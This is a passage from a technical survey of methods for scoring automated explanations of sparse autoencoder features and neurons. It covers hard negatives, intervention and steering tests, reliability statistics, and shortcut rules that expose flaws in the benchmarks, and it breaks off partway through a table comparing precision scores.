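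Fuzzing scores agreed most closely with human ratings. Paulo and colleagues had people compare 81 explanations with 700 passages and rate each match from 1 (the explanation is unrelated to the text) to 4 (it describes the activation of the tokens). The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. Because the top rating requires an explanation to describe token activations, the ratings may favour scores that test tokens. They also don't measure how much other text an explanation would wrongly match.

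### Easy and hard negatives

The difficulty of detection depends mostly on the negatives, the passages where the feature doesn't fire. For a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "stop" is too broad, but it gets a balanced accuracy of 0.98 when the negatives are chosen at random. If all the negatives instead contain phrases such as "bus stop", a scorer that follows this explanation wrongly marks every one as firing, and its balanced accuracy falls to 0.50. The full explanation, "stop" after "don't" or "won't", scores 1.00 on both tests.

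Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They write that random negatives can't show whether a feature fires on a token only in a specific context or wherever it appears, because the random passages are unlikely to contain the token. The problem is worse in larger SAEs because their features are rarer and more specific.

Researchers can find harder negatives by collecting passages on which the feature under test doesn't fire but a neighbouring feature in the same SAE does. Neighbouring features have directions d that are close together, and they often respond to related text. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 but put the results in an appendix, because it hadn't fully dealt with the problem that neighbouring features may fire on the same passage, which then isn't a negative. In 2025, Paulo and colleagues still described hard negatives as a potential approach, and they said the choice of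 passages on which the feature doesn't fire needed improvement.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests explanations with both random negatives and hard ones, which are silent passages that are near misses. The scorer judges one passage at a time, and the researchers compute an AUROC from the odds it gives to "Yes" over "No". For 100 randomly chosen features in each of eight models, the AUROC averages 0.79 with random negatives and 0.68 with hard ones when Qwen writes the explanations and Mistral tests them. With the roles reversed, it falls from 0.76 to 0.68. Chance is 0.5, so hard negatives remove between 30% and 40% of the margin above chance.

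Hard negatives also change which models' features seem easiest to explain. When Qwen wrote the explanations, Gemma 2 9B had the highest score of the eight on random negatives, 0.833, compared with 0.753 for GPT-2. On hard negatives, Gemma scored 0.675 and GPT-2 scored 0.677. Most of the larger model's apparent advantage came from easy comparisons.

The same study tested the 100 features in each model whose removal most damages its predictions. In several models, these features score much worse than random ones. Their scores can also depend heavily on which model writes the explanations and which one tests them. For GPT-2's most important features, the AUROC on random negatives was 0.470 when Qwen explained and Mistral scored, and 0.665 when they swapped. The researchers trace the poor results to massive activations, a few extremely large values inside the network that dominate its activations.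 Many of the most important features in an affected SAE only help reproduce these values jointly, so they may have no clear meaning of their own. When the researchers removed the dominant component before training the SAE, the two GPT-2 scores rose to 0.727 and 0.715. An average over randomly chosen features would hide the poor results, because the most important features make up only about 1% of each SAE.

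Hard negatives also miss some cases. A near miss gets into the test only if the SAE has a feature for it whose direction is close enough to that of the feature being explained. For example, the test may contain no bus stops if no feature represents them.

### Detection as a score for a whole SAE

Researchers also use detection to compare SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies eight measures of quality to more than 200 SAEs. One of them, the automated interpretability score, is a small detection test with results averaged over a sample of an SAE's features.

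Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* For each feature, the benchmark collects 29 windows of 21 tokens. Twelve are the windows where the feature fires most strongly, seven come from its other activations, with stronger ones more likely to be picked, and ten are random. The explainer reads ten of the strongest windows and five of the seven others, with the firing tokens marked. The scorer then reads the remaining fourteen without marks, in shuffled order, and lists the ones where it expects the feature to fire. A window counts as firing if the activation on any of its tokens exceeds 1% of the feature's maximum. The paper's formula for the score is accuracy, the share of the fourteen windows that the scorer sorts correctly, though the paper calls it "average precision" in one place.

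Ten of those fourteen windows are random, and a rare feature will almost never fire in them. A scorer that answered "None" every time would score about 0.71 (10 ÷ 14) without using the explanation. This makes SAEBench scores look higher than those of Paulo and colleagues, who used equal numbers of passages where the feature fires and passages where it doesn't.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured an average score of 0.839 for a widely used SAE with 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B. That is about 11.7 correct windows out of fourteen, but the published score doesn't show which kind of window the scorer got wrong. If it got all ten random windows right, it found fewer than two of the four in which the feature fires, for a balanced accuracy of 0.72. If it found all four, it was wrong about more than two of the random ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.89.

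Chanin also built an SAE with random weights, adjusted so that about as many features fire on each token as in a real SAE. In a smaller version of the test, with 200 features, the random SAE scored 0.694 and the real one scored 0.790. Both scores are close to what a scorer would get by always answering "None".

The score is at least stable, with a standard deviation of 0.004 for the 65,000-feature SAE over five runs with different random samples. Chanin calculates that if two SAEs are each scored in a single run, a gap of more than 0.016 is unlikely to be chance. By that standard, the 65,000-feature SAE is slightly better than its 16,000-feature counterpart, which scored 0.820. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores generally rise with the number of features, which they take to mean that the features of larger SAEs are easier to interpret. But part of the rise could come from the negatives.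 If a larger SAE has rarer and more specific features, random windows are even less like the text on which those features fire, so they are easier to reject.

In another check, Chanin shuffled the directions d among the features of a trained SAE and left the activations f(x) unchanged. Each feature still fired on the same text but added the wrong direction to the model's activations. The automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790, while the three SAEBench measures that alter or remove features all fell sharply. Detection therefore can't distinguish features that fire on the same text but have different effects on the model.

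## Intervention scoring: testing what a feature does to the output

In an intervention, researchers change a feature's value while the model is running and compare the output with what the model would otherwise have produced. Intervention scores measure how well an explanation predicts the difference.

### Information that is present and information the model uses

A feature can carry information that the rest of the model doesn't use. Suppose a neuron fires on every year and on nothing else. The explanation "years" would score almost perfectly on simulation, detection and fuzzing. But if the later layers get the year from other neurons, changing this neuron's value would not affect how the model answers questions about dates.

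The three scores can't reveal this, because a feature's activations are the same whether or not any later layer uses them. Huang and colleagues point out that this matters for editing models. If an explanation leads someone to edit neurons that the model doesn't rely on, the edits will change nothing.

### Swapping a neuron's value between prompts

Huang and colleagues tested for use with an interchange intervention. They run the model on a source prompt, such as "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's value. Then they run it on a base prompt, such as "The year after 2023 is", but put the recorded value in place of the neuron's own. If the model gets the year from this neuron, its answer should change from 2024 to 2001. In general, if z is the neuron's value on source prompt s, the explanation holds for a task when

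answer to b, with the neuron set to z = answer to s

for every pair of base prompt b and source prompt s.

A neuron that fails on one task may still matter for another. Huang and colleagues argue that a single success is strong evidence for an explanation, while each failure makes it less credible. They used two tasks for each of six concepts, and only tasks that GPT-2 XL solves correctly without intervention. The concepts cover about 80,000 of GPT-4's explanations, or 27%.

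| Concept | Share of explanations | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert miles to kilometres; compare two years |
| Verbs | 9% | Give the past tense; tell whether a verb takes an object |
| Locations | 4% | Name a country's capital; name a landmark's city |
| Names of people | 1% | Choose the right pronoun; name the state a governor led |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choose the right tense; name the next day |
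| Plural nouns | 0.1% | Choose the right verb form; choose the right pronoun |

For each task, they filled a template with at least 30 words or numbers and paired the resulting prompts at random to make 256 pairs, each with a base prompt and a source prompt. The metric, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs for which the model gives the source prompt's answer.

They found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way, so most of the results concern groups of neurons. They ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations tied them to the concept, then swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to all of them. For comparison, they also swapped randomly chosen neurons. A second comparison, the activation-correlation baseline, doesn't use explanations. It picks neurons whose activations were high on words that fit the concept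 and low on the other words in the test prompts.

On most tasks, the neurons that GPT-4's explanations picked out did about as well as random ones. Neurons explained as responding to numbers did better than random, but far worse than the activation-correlation baseline. Huang and colleagues conclude that using these explanations to decide which neurons to edit works about as well as choosing neurons at random.

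The activation-correlation baseline had an advantage because it chose neurons using the test prompts themselves. That doesn't affect the comparison with random neurons, which is more damaging. The layers did contain the relevant information, since swapping every neuron in a layer had a strong effect, especially in the first layer. There, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect, but that is still about 1,280 of 6,400 neurons, so the concepts were spread widely. Part of the failure therefore comes from explaining neurons one at a time, and the result doesn't carry over directly to SAE features.

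### Scoring the text that an altered feature produces

An interchange intervention needs a task whose answer depends on the concept, and researchers can't design one for each of 100,000 features. The intervention score of Paulo and colleagues needs no task. They increase the feature's value while the model writes, then measure whether the text it writes makes the explanation more likely:

S = average over prompts of [ log p(z | altered text) − log p(z | normal text) ]

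Here z is the explanation, and p is the probability that the scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, gives z as the continuation of a passage followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of". For example, if the explanation is "reputation" and its probability is 0.002 after the normal text and 0.05 after the altered text, that prompt contributes log(0.05 ÷ 0.002) ≈ 3.2. If the two probabilities are equal on a second prompt, that prompt contributes 0, and the score is the average, 1.6. The score measures how much more probable the explanation is after the altered text than after the normal text.

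Paulo and colleagues make each prompt by cutting off a passage at the first token where the feature fires. They then raise the feature's value from that token on and let the model write up to eight more tokens. They use ten prompts to write the explanation and thirty others to score it. They give the explainer model the ten prompts and the tokens whose probability rose most after each, and ask it only which outputs the feature promotes. In a worked example from the instructions, the tokens whose probability rose most include "4", "10" and "one", and the explanation is "numbers".

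A large enough increase makes almost any feature easy to explain, because the model ends up writing the same thing whatever the prompt. A feature could then get a higher score than another just because the researchers pushed it harder. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at a fixed strength, which they define as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal and altered predictions for the next token:

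σ = average over prompts of Σ p(t) · log( p(t) ÷ q(t) )

The sum is over all possible next tokens t, where p(t) is the normal probability of t and q(t) is the altered one. If the intervention changes nothing, the divergence is 0. If there are only two possible tokens and their probabilities change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51. For each feature, the researchers search for the increase that brings the divergence to within 10% of a chosen target.

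At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, explanations of SAE features scored higher than explanations of features from an SAE with random weights and explanations shuffled among the features. We would expect these results if the score measures something real. Scores were higher in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output, but random features were hard to explain in every layer.

The intervention score was also slightly negatively correlated with the fuzzing score, so features that were hard to explain by when they fire tended to be a little easier to explain by their effect. But the two scores were for different explanations of each feature, one written from the text on which it fires and the other from the tokens it promotes. The correlation therefore doesn't show how well an explanation written from firing text predicts the feature's effect.

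### Matching explanations to steered text

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests the same explanations on what makes a feature fire and on how the feature affects the output. In the first test, which is input-based, a language model reads the explanation and writes five sentences that should make the feature fire and five that shouldn't. The explanation passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the five that should make it fire.

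The output-based test uses steering, which means raising a feature's value to push the model's writing towards a concept. The model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four steering strengths set by KL divergence, which gives twelve texts. The researchers repeat this for two other features chosen at random. A judge, GPT-4o mini, reads the explanation and picks which of the three sets of texts matches it. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

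They compared three ways of writing explanations. The usual method shows the explainer the top-activating examples. The second, vocabulary projection, multiplies the feature's direction d by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token:

w = W · LayerNorm(d)

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before this step. The explainer gets the tokens with the highest and lowest values in w. Finding them takes one matrix multiplication and no text. The third method, token change, raises the feature's value on 32 random passages and shows the explainer the tokens whose scores moved most. Only token change measures the feature's effect directly, because vocabulary projection skips the layers between the feature and the output.

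Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested about 12,000 neurons and SAE features from four models. Explanations from top-activating examples did better on the input-based test, while those from vocabulary projection and token change did better on the output-based test. The gaps were often large, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6% of explanations from top-activating examples passed the input-based test, compared with 71.2% from vocabulary projection and 74.0% from token change. Transluce had chosen its explanations of the same neurons by simulation score, and 89.8% of them passed. But they did worse than explanations from vocabulary projection and token change on the output-based test, so choosing explanations by simulation score doesn't select for accuracy about a neuron's effect on the output.

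For SAE features in the residual stream (the running total of activations that each layer reads and adds to) of Gemma 2 2B, 49.2% of explanations from top-activating examples passed the output-based test, compared with 56.5% from vocabulary projection and 54.9% from token change. These pass rates overstate how good the explanations are, because the judge can pick the right set by guessing. If the judge either recognises the right set or picks one at random, it recognised the set for about 24% of features using explanations from top-activating examples and about 35% using those from vocabulary projection.

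Combining the methods worked best. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence raised the pass rates for Gemma 2 by 6 to 10 points over the best single method on both tests. Concatenating the explanations from all three methods worked best on the output-based test, while writing a single explanation from the combined evidence was generally better on the input-based test.

To see why the combination helps, the researchers took 100 features and compared explanations based on top-activating examples with explanations based on vocabulary projection, using only explanations that passed both tests. In 41% of cases the two were similar. In 23% the output explanation was a more general version of the input one, in another 23% each included information missing from the other, and in 13% they had no clear relation. For example, one feature fires on text about competition in business and finance, and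 amplifying it makes the model write about war. The feature's role is unclear from either fact alone, but together they point to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Explaining a feature by its effect on the output also works for some features that never seem to fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B for which Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their explanations, listed no activating text. They built prompts from the tokens that these features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those from the feed-forward layers, which contain the model's neurons. For most of the features that activated, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

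### Features that are easier to explain by their effect

Paulo and colleagues call a feature an output feature if its effect on the output is easy to describe. Their example is the "reputation" feature described earlier, from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, which fires where a word about reputation is likely to come next. An explainer describing where the feature fires would have to predict from a passage what the model is about to write, which means repeating much of the model's computation. An explainer describing the feature's effect only has to identify the common topic of the words it promotes. The explanation written from text where the feature fires had a detection score of 0.6, not far above chance, even though the feature has a simple explanation.

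Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned the distinction into two numbers. They take the twenty tokens that vocabulary projection ranks highest for a feature. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they raise the feature's value sharply while the model reads "In my experience," and compute

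P = (1 − r ÷ V) × p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r is its rank among all tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the intervention minus P without it. For a highly ranked token the first factor is close to 1, so the score is roughly the probability that the intervention adds.

| Feature in Gemma 2 2B | Input score | Output score | Effect of steering |
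|---|---|---|---|
| "primary", layer 8 | 0.82 | 0.000005 | None at low strength, then repeats "school" |
| "hair", layer 22 | 0 | 0.81 | Writes fluently about a girl's hair |
| "contact", layer 18 | 0.87 | 0.22 | Repeats "lenses" |

An explanation can correctly describe when a feature fires but mislead about how the feature affects the output. For example, the "primary" feature fires on the word "primary", but steering with it doesn't make the model write that word. Instead, the model continues with "school", as though it had just read "primary". The "contact" feature, one of the few with fairly high values on both scores, also promotes a word that tends to follow the one it fires on.

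Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the reverse was true, and in the layers between, both were low. An input score near zero shows only that a feature fires on different tokens from the ones it promotes. Its firing may still be easy to describe. For example, a feature that fires on "blonde" and promotes "hair" would have an input score of zero.

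They also found that dropping features with low output scores makes steering work better. They tested this on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, using SAE features in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, or by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The gain is roughly threefold if the filtered scores are instead compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that the benchmark's creators reported. Arad and colleagues suggest that their higher unfiltered scores may come from different test instructions or from an unstable judge. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored above 1.07 at both layers.

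### Explaining both ends in 2026

*From Input to Output* (2026) introduces an agent called DAFI that writes three explanations for each SAE feature. One describes what makes the feature fire, another what it promotes, and the third how the two are connected. The agent tests each explanation and revises those that fail, for at most ten rounds.

The input score is the harmonic mean of the share of fitting prompts on which the feature fires and the share of near misses on which it does not. For the output score, the researchers raise the feature's value and record how the model's score for each possible next token changes. They take the share of the total rise that comes from tokens fitting the explanation, then subtract a penalty for suppressed tokens that the explanation wrongly covers. If the total rise is 10, the fitting tokens account for 7 of it, and the explanation also covers a token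 that fell by 2, the output score is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, which is the pass mark. A language model rates the third explanation from 1 to 5.

On 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, DAFI averaged 91.4% on the input score, against 78.3% for SAGE, another agent, which explains only when features fire. On the output score, DAFI averaged 66.7%, against 27.8% for token change. DAFI used about 758,000 tokens per feature, while token change used fewer than 5,000. The comparison favours DAFI because it revises its explanations against these same scores and keeps the best attempt, whereas token change writes only one explanation. DAFI scored lower on a second model, Qwen3 1.7B, with 75.3% on input and 41.7% on output. These scores were 80.5% and 49.0% when it could reuse strategies learned on Gemma.

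For 215 features, both the input and output explanations passed. In 29.3% of these, the two explanations described the same concept. One such feature fires on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". In 63.7%, the concepts were different but related, as with a feature that fires on tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. The remaining 7% had no established connection, such as a feature that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". Gur-Arieh and colleagues found similar explanations more often, in 41% of cases, but the two studies defined the categories differently. In both studies, most features promoted a different concept from the one they fired on, although in many cases the two were related.

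In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write one explanation per feature and use Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests to score how well it describes both the inputs that activate the feature and the feature's effect on the output. They insert the feature's direction into a language model's activations and train the model to write the explanation. The model first learns to imitate explanations from Neuronpedia. It then writes several candidates for each new feature, and a second language model writes texts to fit each candidate. Training favours the candidates whose texts activate the feature most strongly. The table shows the percentage of these explanations that pass each test, alongside the percentage for Neuronpedia's explanations by GPT-5.

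| Model and layer tested | GPT-5, input | GPT-5, output | SAEExplainer, input | SAEExplainer, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first layer | 77.0 | 63.3 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, second layer | 86.3 | 64.0 | 84.3 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first layer | 63.3 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second layer | 77.3 | 75.7 | 77.7 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, first layer | 72.7 | 62.0 | 82.7 | 67.7 |
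| Gemma 2 27B, second layer | 46.7 | 40.0 | 51.0 | 38.3 |

SAEExplainer did better on the output-based test in five of the six settings, although its training rewarded only how well explanations captured what makes a feature fire. Describing this more exactly therefore seems to help somewhat in describing the feature's effect on the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the first round of this training raised the input-based pass rate by 20 points and the output-based rate by only 5. In Gemma 2 9B, the input-based rate stayed above 80% in the deepest layers tested while the output-based rate kept falling. This may be because, as Arad and colleagues found, features in late layers tend to promote different tokens from those they fire on.

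### What remains noisy

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe their output-based test as fairly noisy. Averaged over thousands of features, the results are stable to within about two percentage points, but each feature gets only a single pass or fail, and a useless explanation passes a third of the time. The wrong answers are also easy to reject because they come from random features. If the explanation is "food" and the feature promotes only names of cheeses, the judge will probably still pick the right set, unless one of the other two features also relates to food. Using steered text from similar features would make the test harder, just as hard negatives make detection more demanding.

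The choice of intervention also affects the score. The "primary" feature does nothing visible at low strength and produces repetitive text at high strength, so an explanation of its effect depends on the strength the researchers choose. Fixing the KL divergence makes the average change in next-token predictions equal across features, but it can push a feature to a value that it would never reach on ordinary text. Explanations built from lists of tokens may also miss the effects of some features, such as those that track a token's position in a passage, because these features may not promote any recognisable set of words.

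Language models do much of the judging, and they don't always agree. In *From Input to Output*, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same pass-or-fail decision on 87.1% of output explanations and 80.4% of explanations of how input and output connect. Two human experts checked the automatic verdicts on how input and output connect for a sample of 40 features. One agreed with 95.0% of them and the other with 92.5%.

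Scores with similar names can measure different things. Explanations from the token change method passed Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output-based test for 54.9% of residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, and averaged 27.8% on DAFI's output score for the same kind of feature. The first figure is a pass rate with a floor of about 33%, while the second can be negative.

Even the practical benefit of filtering by output score is uncertain. *From Input to Output* tested Arad and colleagues' filter on 500 AxBench concepts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model than the one Arad and colleagues used for their benchmark results. Selecting features with DAFI's explanations worked 30.5% better than that filter and 23.2% better than no filter. If both percentages refer to the same measure, the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter.

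## How far the scores can be trusted

Researchers use these scores to compare explanations, features and whole SAEs. These comparisons are meaningful only if a second run gives about the same score and the score depends on what the explanation says. Even then, a high score may not show that the feature reflects anything the model has learned. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found problems in all three respects.

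### Repeating the measurement

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures how much a feature's score changes when details of the procedure change. It uses about 250 SAE features per experiment, from Pythia-160M, a small model from EleutherAI, and Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model. The researchers computed simulation, detection and fuzzing scores, and a fourth called purity. For purity, a language model labels passages 0, 1 or 2 for the concept in the explanation. The score is high if the passages on which the feature fires most strongly are the ones that contain the concept.

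They changed one thing at a time: the corpus (two collections of general text called the Pile and C4, Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub), the random draw of passages from one corpus, the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini), or the wording of the explanation. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

To summarise the results they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within features)

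The variance between features measures how much scores differ from one feature to another, and the variance within features measures how much one feature's score changes from run to run. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. The researchers count that as good and anything below 0.5 as poor. At 0, a feature's score in one run gives no information about its score in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores for one feature differ more than scores for different features do.

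In each cell of this table, the first ICC is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

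Rewording an explanation barely affects its simulation or detection score, and detection scores are also largely stable when the explainer changes. The choice of passages matters far more. With a new random sample from the same corpus, the features' simulation scores were essentially unrelated to their previous ones.

Fuzzing did poorly under every change, including rewording, and the researchers conclude that nobody should rely on it alone. This is hard to reconcile with Paulo and colleagues' finding that fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than the other scores did, because a score that is mostly noise can't correlate well with anything. The two studies used different models, features and scorers. A low ICC can also mean that the features' scores are close together, so even small changes from run to run look large by comparison.

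Most of this instability disappears in the averages. Across the four corpora, the average detection score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. Suppose 250 features all have a true score of 0.7, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average will typically be off by only 0.2 ÷ √250 ≈ 0.013, so two runs will give nearly the same average. But the ten highest-scoring features will mostly be those whose errors raised their scores the most, and a second run will produce a different ten. For the same reason, Chanin could find that an SAE's average score hardly moved over five runs, even if the scores of individual features did.

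To check the rankings, the researchers compared the highest-scoring features from two runs. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, and compared it with the overlap expected by chance. Two unrelated top-ten lists drawn from 250 features share 0.4 features on average. For simulation, detection and purity, the top ten and top twenty from two random draws overlapped about as much as unrelated lists would, or less. When only the wording changed, the overlap of the top ten was more than 40 times the chance level for simulation and detection on Apertus-8B. People who pick features by score, for example to steer a model or to include in a circuit diagram, rely on these rankings, not on the average.

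The researchers caution that a feature that scores well on the Pile and badly on GitHub code may be specific to one kind of text, in which case the change in its score is real. Such specificity can't easily explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. For simulation, the top-ten lists from those two overlapped only 0.68 times as much as chance would give, on both models. The number of sampled Pythia features that fired at least once also varied by corpus, from 258 on the Pile to 215 on Wikipedia.

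All this makes it hard to say which kind of SAE has the most interpretable features. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and SAE design for less than 7%. The largest share for SAE design was 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 50%. Differences between designs also depended on the type of score. On Pythia-160M, two designs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but by 0.01 on fuzzing. Zhang and Wang report that it is hard to show statistically significant differences between SAE designs with automated scores, and quote members of Anthropic's team who found that most variants perform about equally well.

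Checking whether different runs produce similar explanations doesn't reveal unstable scores, because the explanations stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot. The researchers recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws, and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap between top lists is less than twice the chance level. They tested only one scorer, one layer per model and at most 267 features per condition. Paulo and colleagues found that scores also change with the scorer, as did Chen, so the variation between published studies is probably larger than the table suggests.

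### Scoring without the explanation

A score could be perfectly repeatable and still not depend on the explanation. In a single-author preprint, Chen tested for this by comparing the scores of language models with those of simple rules that ignore the explanation, on the same test items.

Chen used 1,001 stored runs of Neuronpedia's fuzzing test, covering 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Each run has twenty passages on which the feature fires and five on which it doesn't. Neuronpedia cuts the firing passages to 17 tokens around the point where the feature fires most strongly, so the strongest activation is on the ninth token, the centre, in 91.3% of them. Fuzzing marks the tokens where the feature fires, so the centre token almost always has a mark. In the passages where the feature doesn't fire, the program picks positions to mark at random, but it restarts its random number generator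 from the same seed each time, so the marks land in the same places in every passage and almost never on the centre.

Chen's rule is to answer "yes" if the centre token has a mark and "no" otherwise. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. Another rule, which uses only the number of marks, reached 0.969. Non-firing passages had 3.6 marks on average, and firing passages had 1.9.

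The 0.979 is quite uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen had to rebuild the marks from the program's code and infer which version had produced them. If the marked positions in the non-firing passages were really random, the centre rule would score 0.880. That average is still above 0.838, but the rule would beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is too close to half to be a clear win. The counting rule's result is more secure because it doesn't depend on where the marks are.

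Chen also worked out how well any rule of this kind can do. Let D be the largest gap between the probability that a firing passage has some property of its marks and the probability that a non-firing passage has the same property. D is 0 if the marks look alike in both groups and 1 if they never do. Then

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + D)

If the centre has a mark in 95% of firing passages and in 5% of the others, D is at least 0.90, and a rule that checks only the centre has a balanced accuracy of 0.95. If D is 0, no rule based on marks alone can do better than 0.5. One remedy is to give each non-firing passage the same pattern of marks as a randomly chosen firing one. Chen derived this remedy but didn't build a test with it.

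Other versions of the test give the answer away differently:

- Newer Neuronpedia runs for Gemma 2 2B use passages of 127 tokens with the strongest activation anywhere in them, and the centre rule falls to 0.552. The counting rule scores 0.981, against 0.794 for the language models, though Chen found only 27 of these runs, covering 12 features.
- EleutherAI's current software, delphi, marks the same position in every non-firing passage. Only 4.3% of firing passages have a mark there, so a rule that checks this one position scores 0.978. The software also showed the explainer 10 of the 50 passages on which it later tested each explanation.
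- SAEBench shows its passages without marks, so these rules have nothing to work with.

None of this proves that the language models use the marks as a shortcut. Chen looked for fuzzing items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer and found only 16 for each of three scorers. Each scorer accepted nine or ten of the 11 firing passages with no mark on the centre and rejected all five non-firing passages with a marked centre. But the scorers tended to be more accurate on features where counting marks also worked well, with a rank correlation of about 0.3, so it isn't clear whether the number of marks influenced them.

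Simulation scores have a different weakness, the credit that a simulator gets for knowing only which passages the feature fires in. Chen separates this from the credit for finding the right tokens with the formula

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's average from both, and r_b is the correlation between the passages' real and predicted averages. η² is the share of the variance in real activations that comes from differences between passage averages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. The first term is the part of the score that comes from variation within passages, and the second is the part that comes from differences between them. With r_w = 0.3, r_b = 0.9, η = 0.3 and η̂ = 0.5, the terms are about 0.25 and 0.135, and the score is about 0.38.

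A predictor that assigns every token its passage's true average activation scores exactly η. On the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's data, η averaged 0.288, well above GPT-4's average score of 0.160. The commercial model Jev beat GPT-4 by 0.037 on these neurons, but about 0.027 of that lead came from differences between passages and only 0.010 from differences within them.

Chen then built a fairer test for 49 GPT-2 small features, using 64-token windows of ordinary web text. For each feature, five windows contained a token on which it fired, at a random position, and five were chosen at random. The table shows average simulation scores.

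| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Jev with the real explanation | 0.331 |
| Jev with another feature's explanation | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the real explanation | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with another feature's explanation | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| Best position for each feature, chosen using the real activations | 0.171 |
| Each window's true average activation | 0.166 |

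Shuffling the explanations removes nearly all of a simulator's score, so on these windows the scores depend on the content of the explanations. Most of Jev's score, 0.285 of the 0.331, comes from picking out the right tokens within a window. Llama's result is weaker because, although Llama scores far higher with the right explanations than with the wrong ones, it scores no higher than a rule that picks the most favourable position for each feature.

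Jev scored 0.478 for the same 49 features on Neuronpedia's stored passages, and 44 of them scored higher there than on the natural windows. A rule that predicts firing only on the centre token scored about 0.72 on the stored passages, much better than Jev. Some of the drop on natural windows may have other causes, since those windows are longer and more of them are random.

Inflated scores would do less harm if they still ranked the features correctly. Before running the analysis, Chen decided to count the centre position as harmful if Jev's scores on the stored passages correlated more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with Jev's own scores on natural windows. The rank correlation was 0.512 with the centre rule and 0.732 with the natural windows, so Chen concluded that the position had not been shown to reorder the features. The test used one scorer, one SAE and 49 features, so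 it might have missed a partial reordering. Chen also had no case of known harm to check that the test could detect one.

The shortcut is a clearer danger when researchers train a scorer on such data. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages of 360 features to predict where each feature fires. It scored 0.526 on new features, but an identical model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. The score of the model trained with explanations fell to 0.193 on the natural windows. Transluce's simulator was also trained to predict activations from explanations, though on different data, and Chen didn't test it. Chen recommends that researchers publish each score alongside the best score a rule can get without the explanation.

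### Damaged explanations and untrained models

Another way to check a score is to apply it to something that ought to score badly. Oikarinen and colleagues did this by damaging correct explanations. One test, described earlier, adds false matches. The other mimics an explanation that is too narrow by removing half of the correct matches at random. A good metric should give a lower score in both tests.

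Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both match a neuron's explanation and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that do either or both.

| | Correct explanation | Half the matches removed | 100 false matches added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
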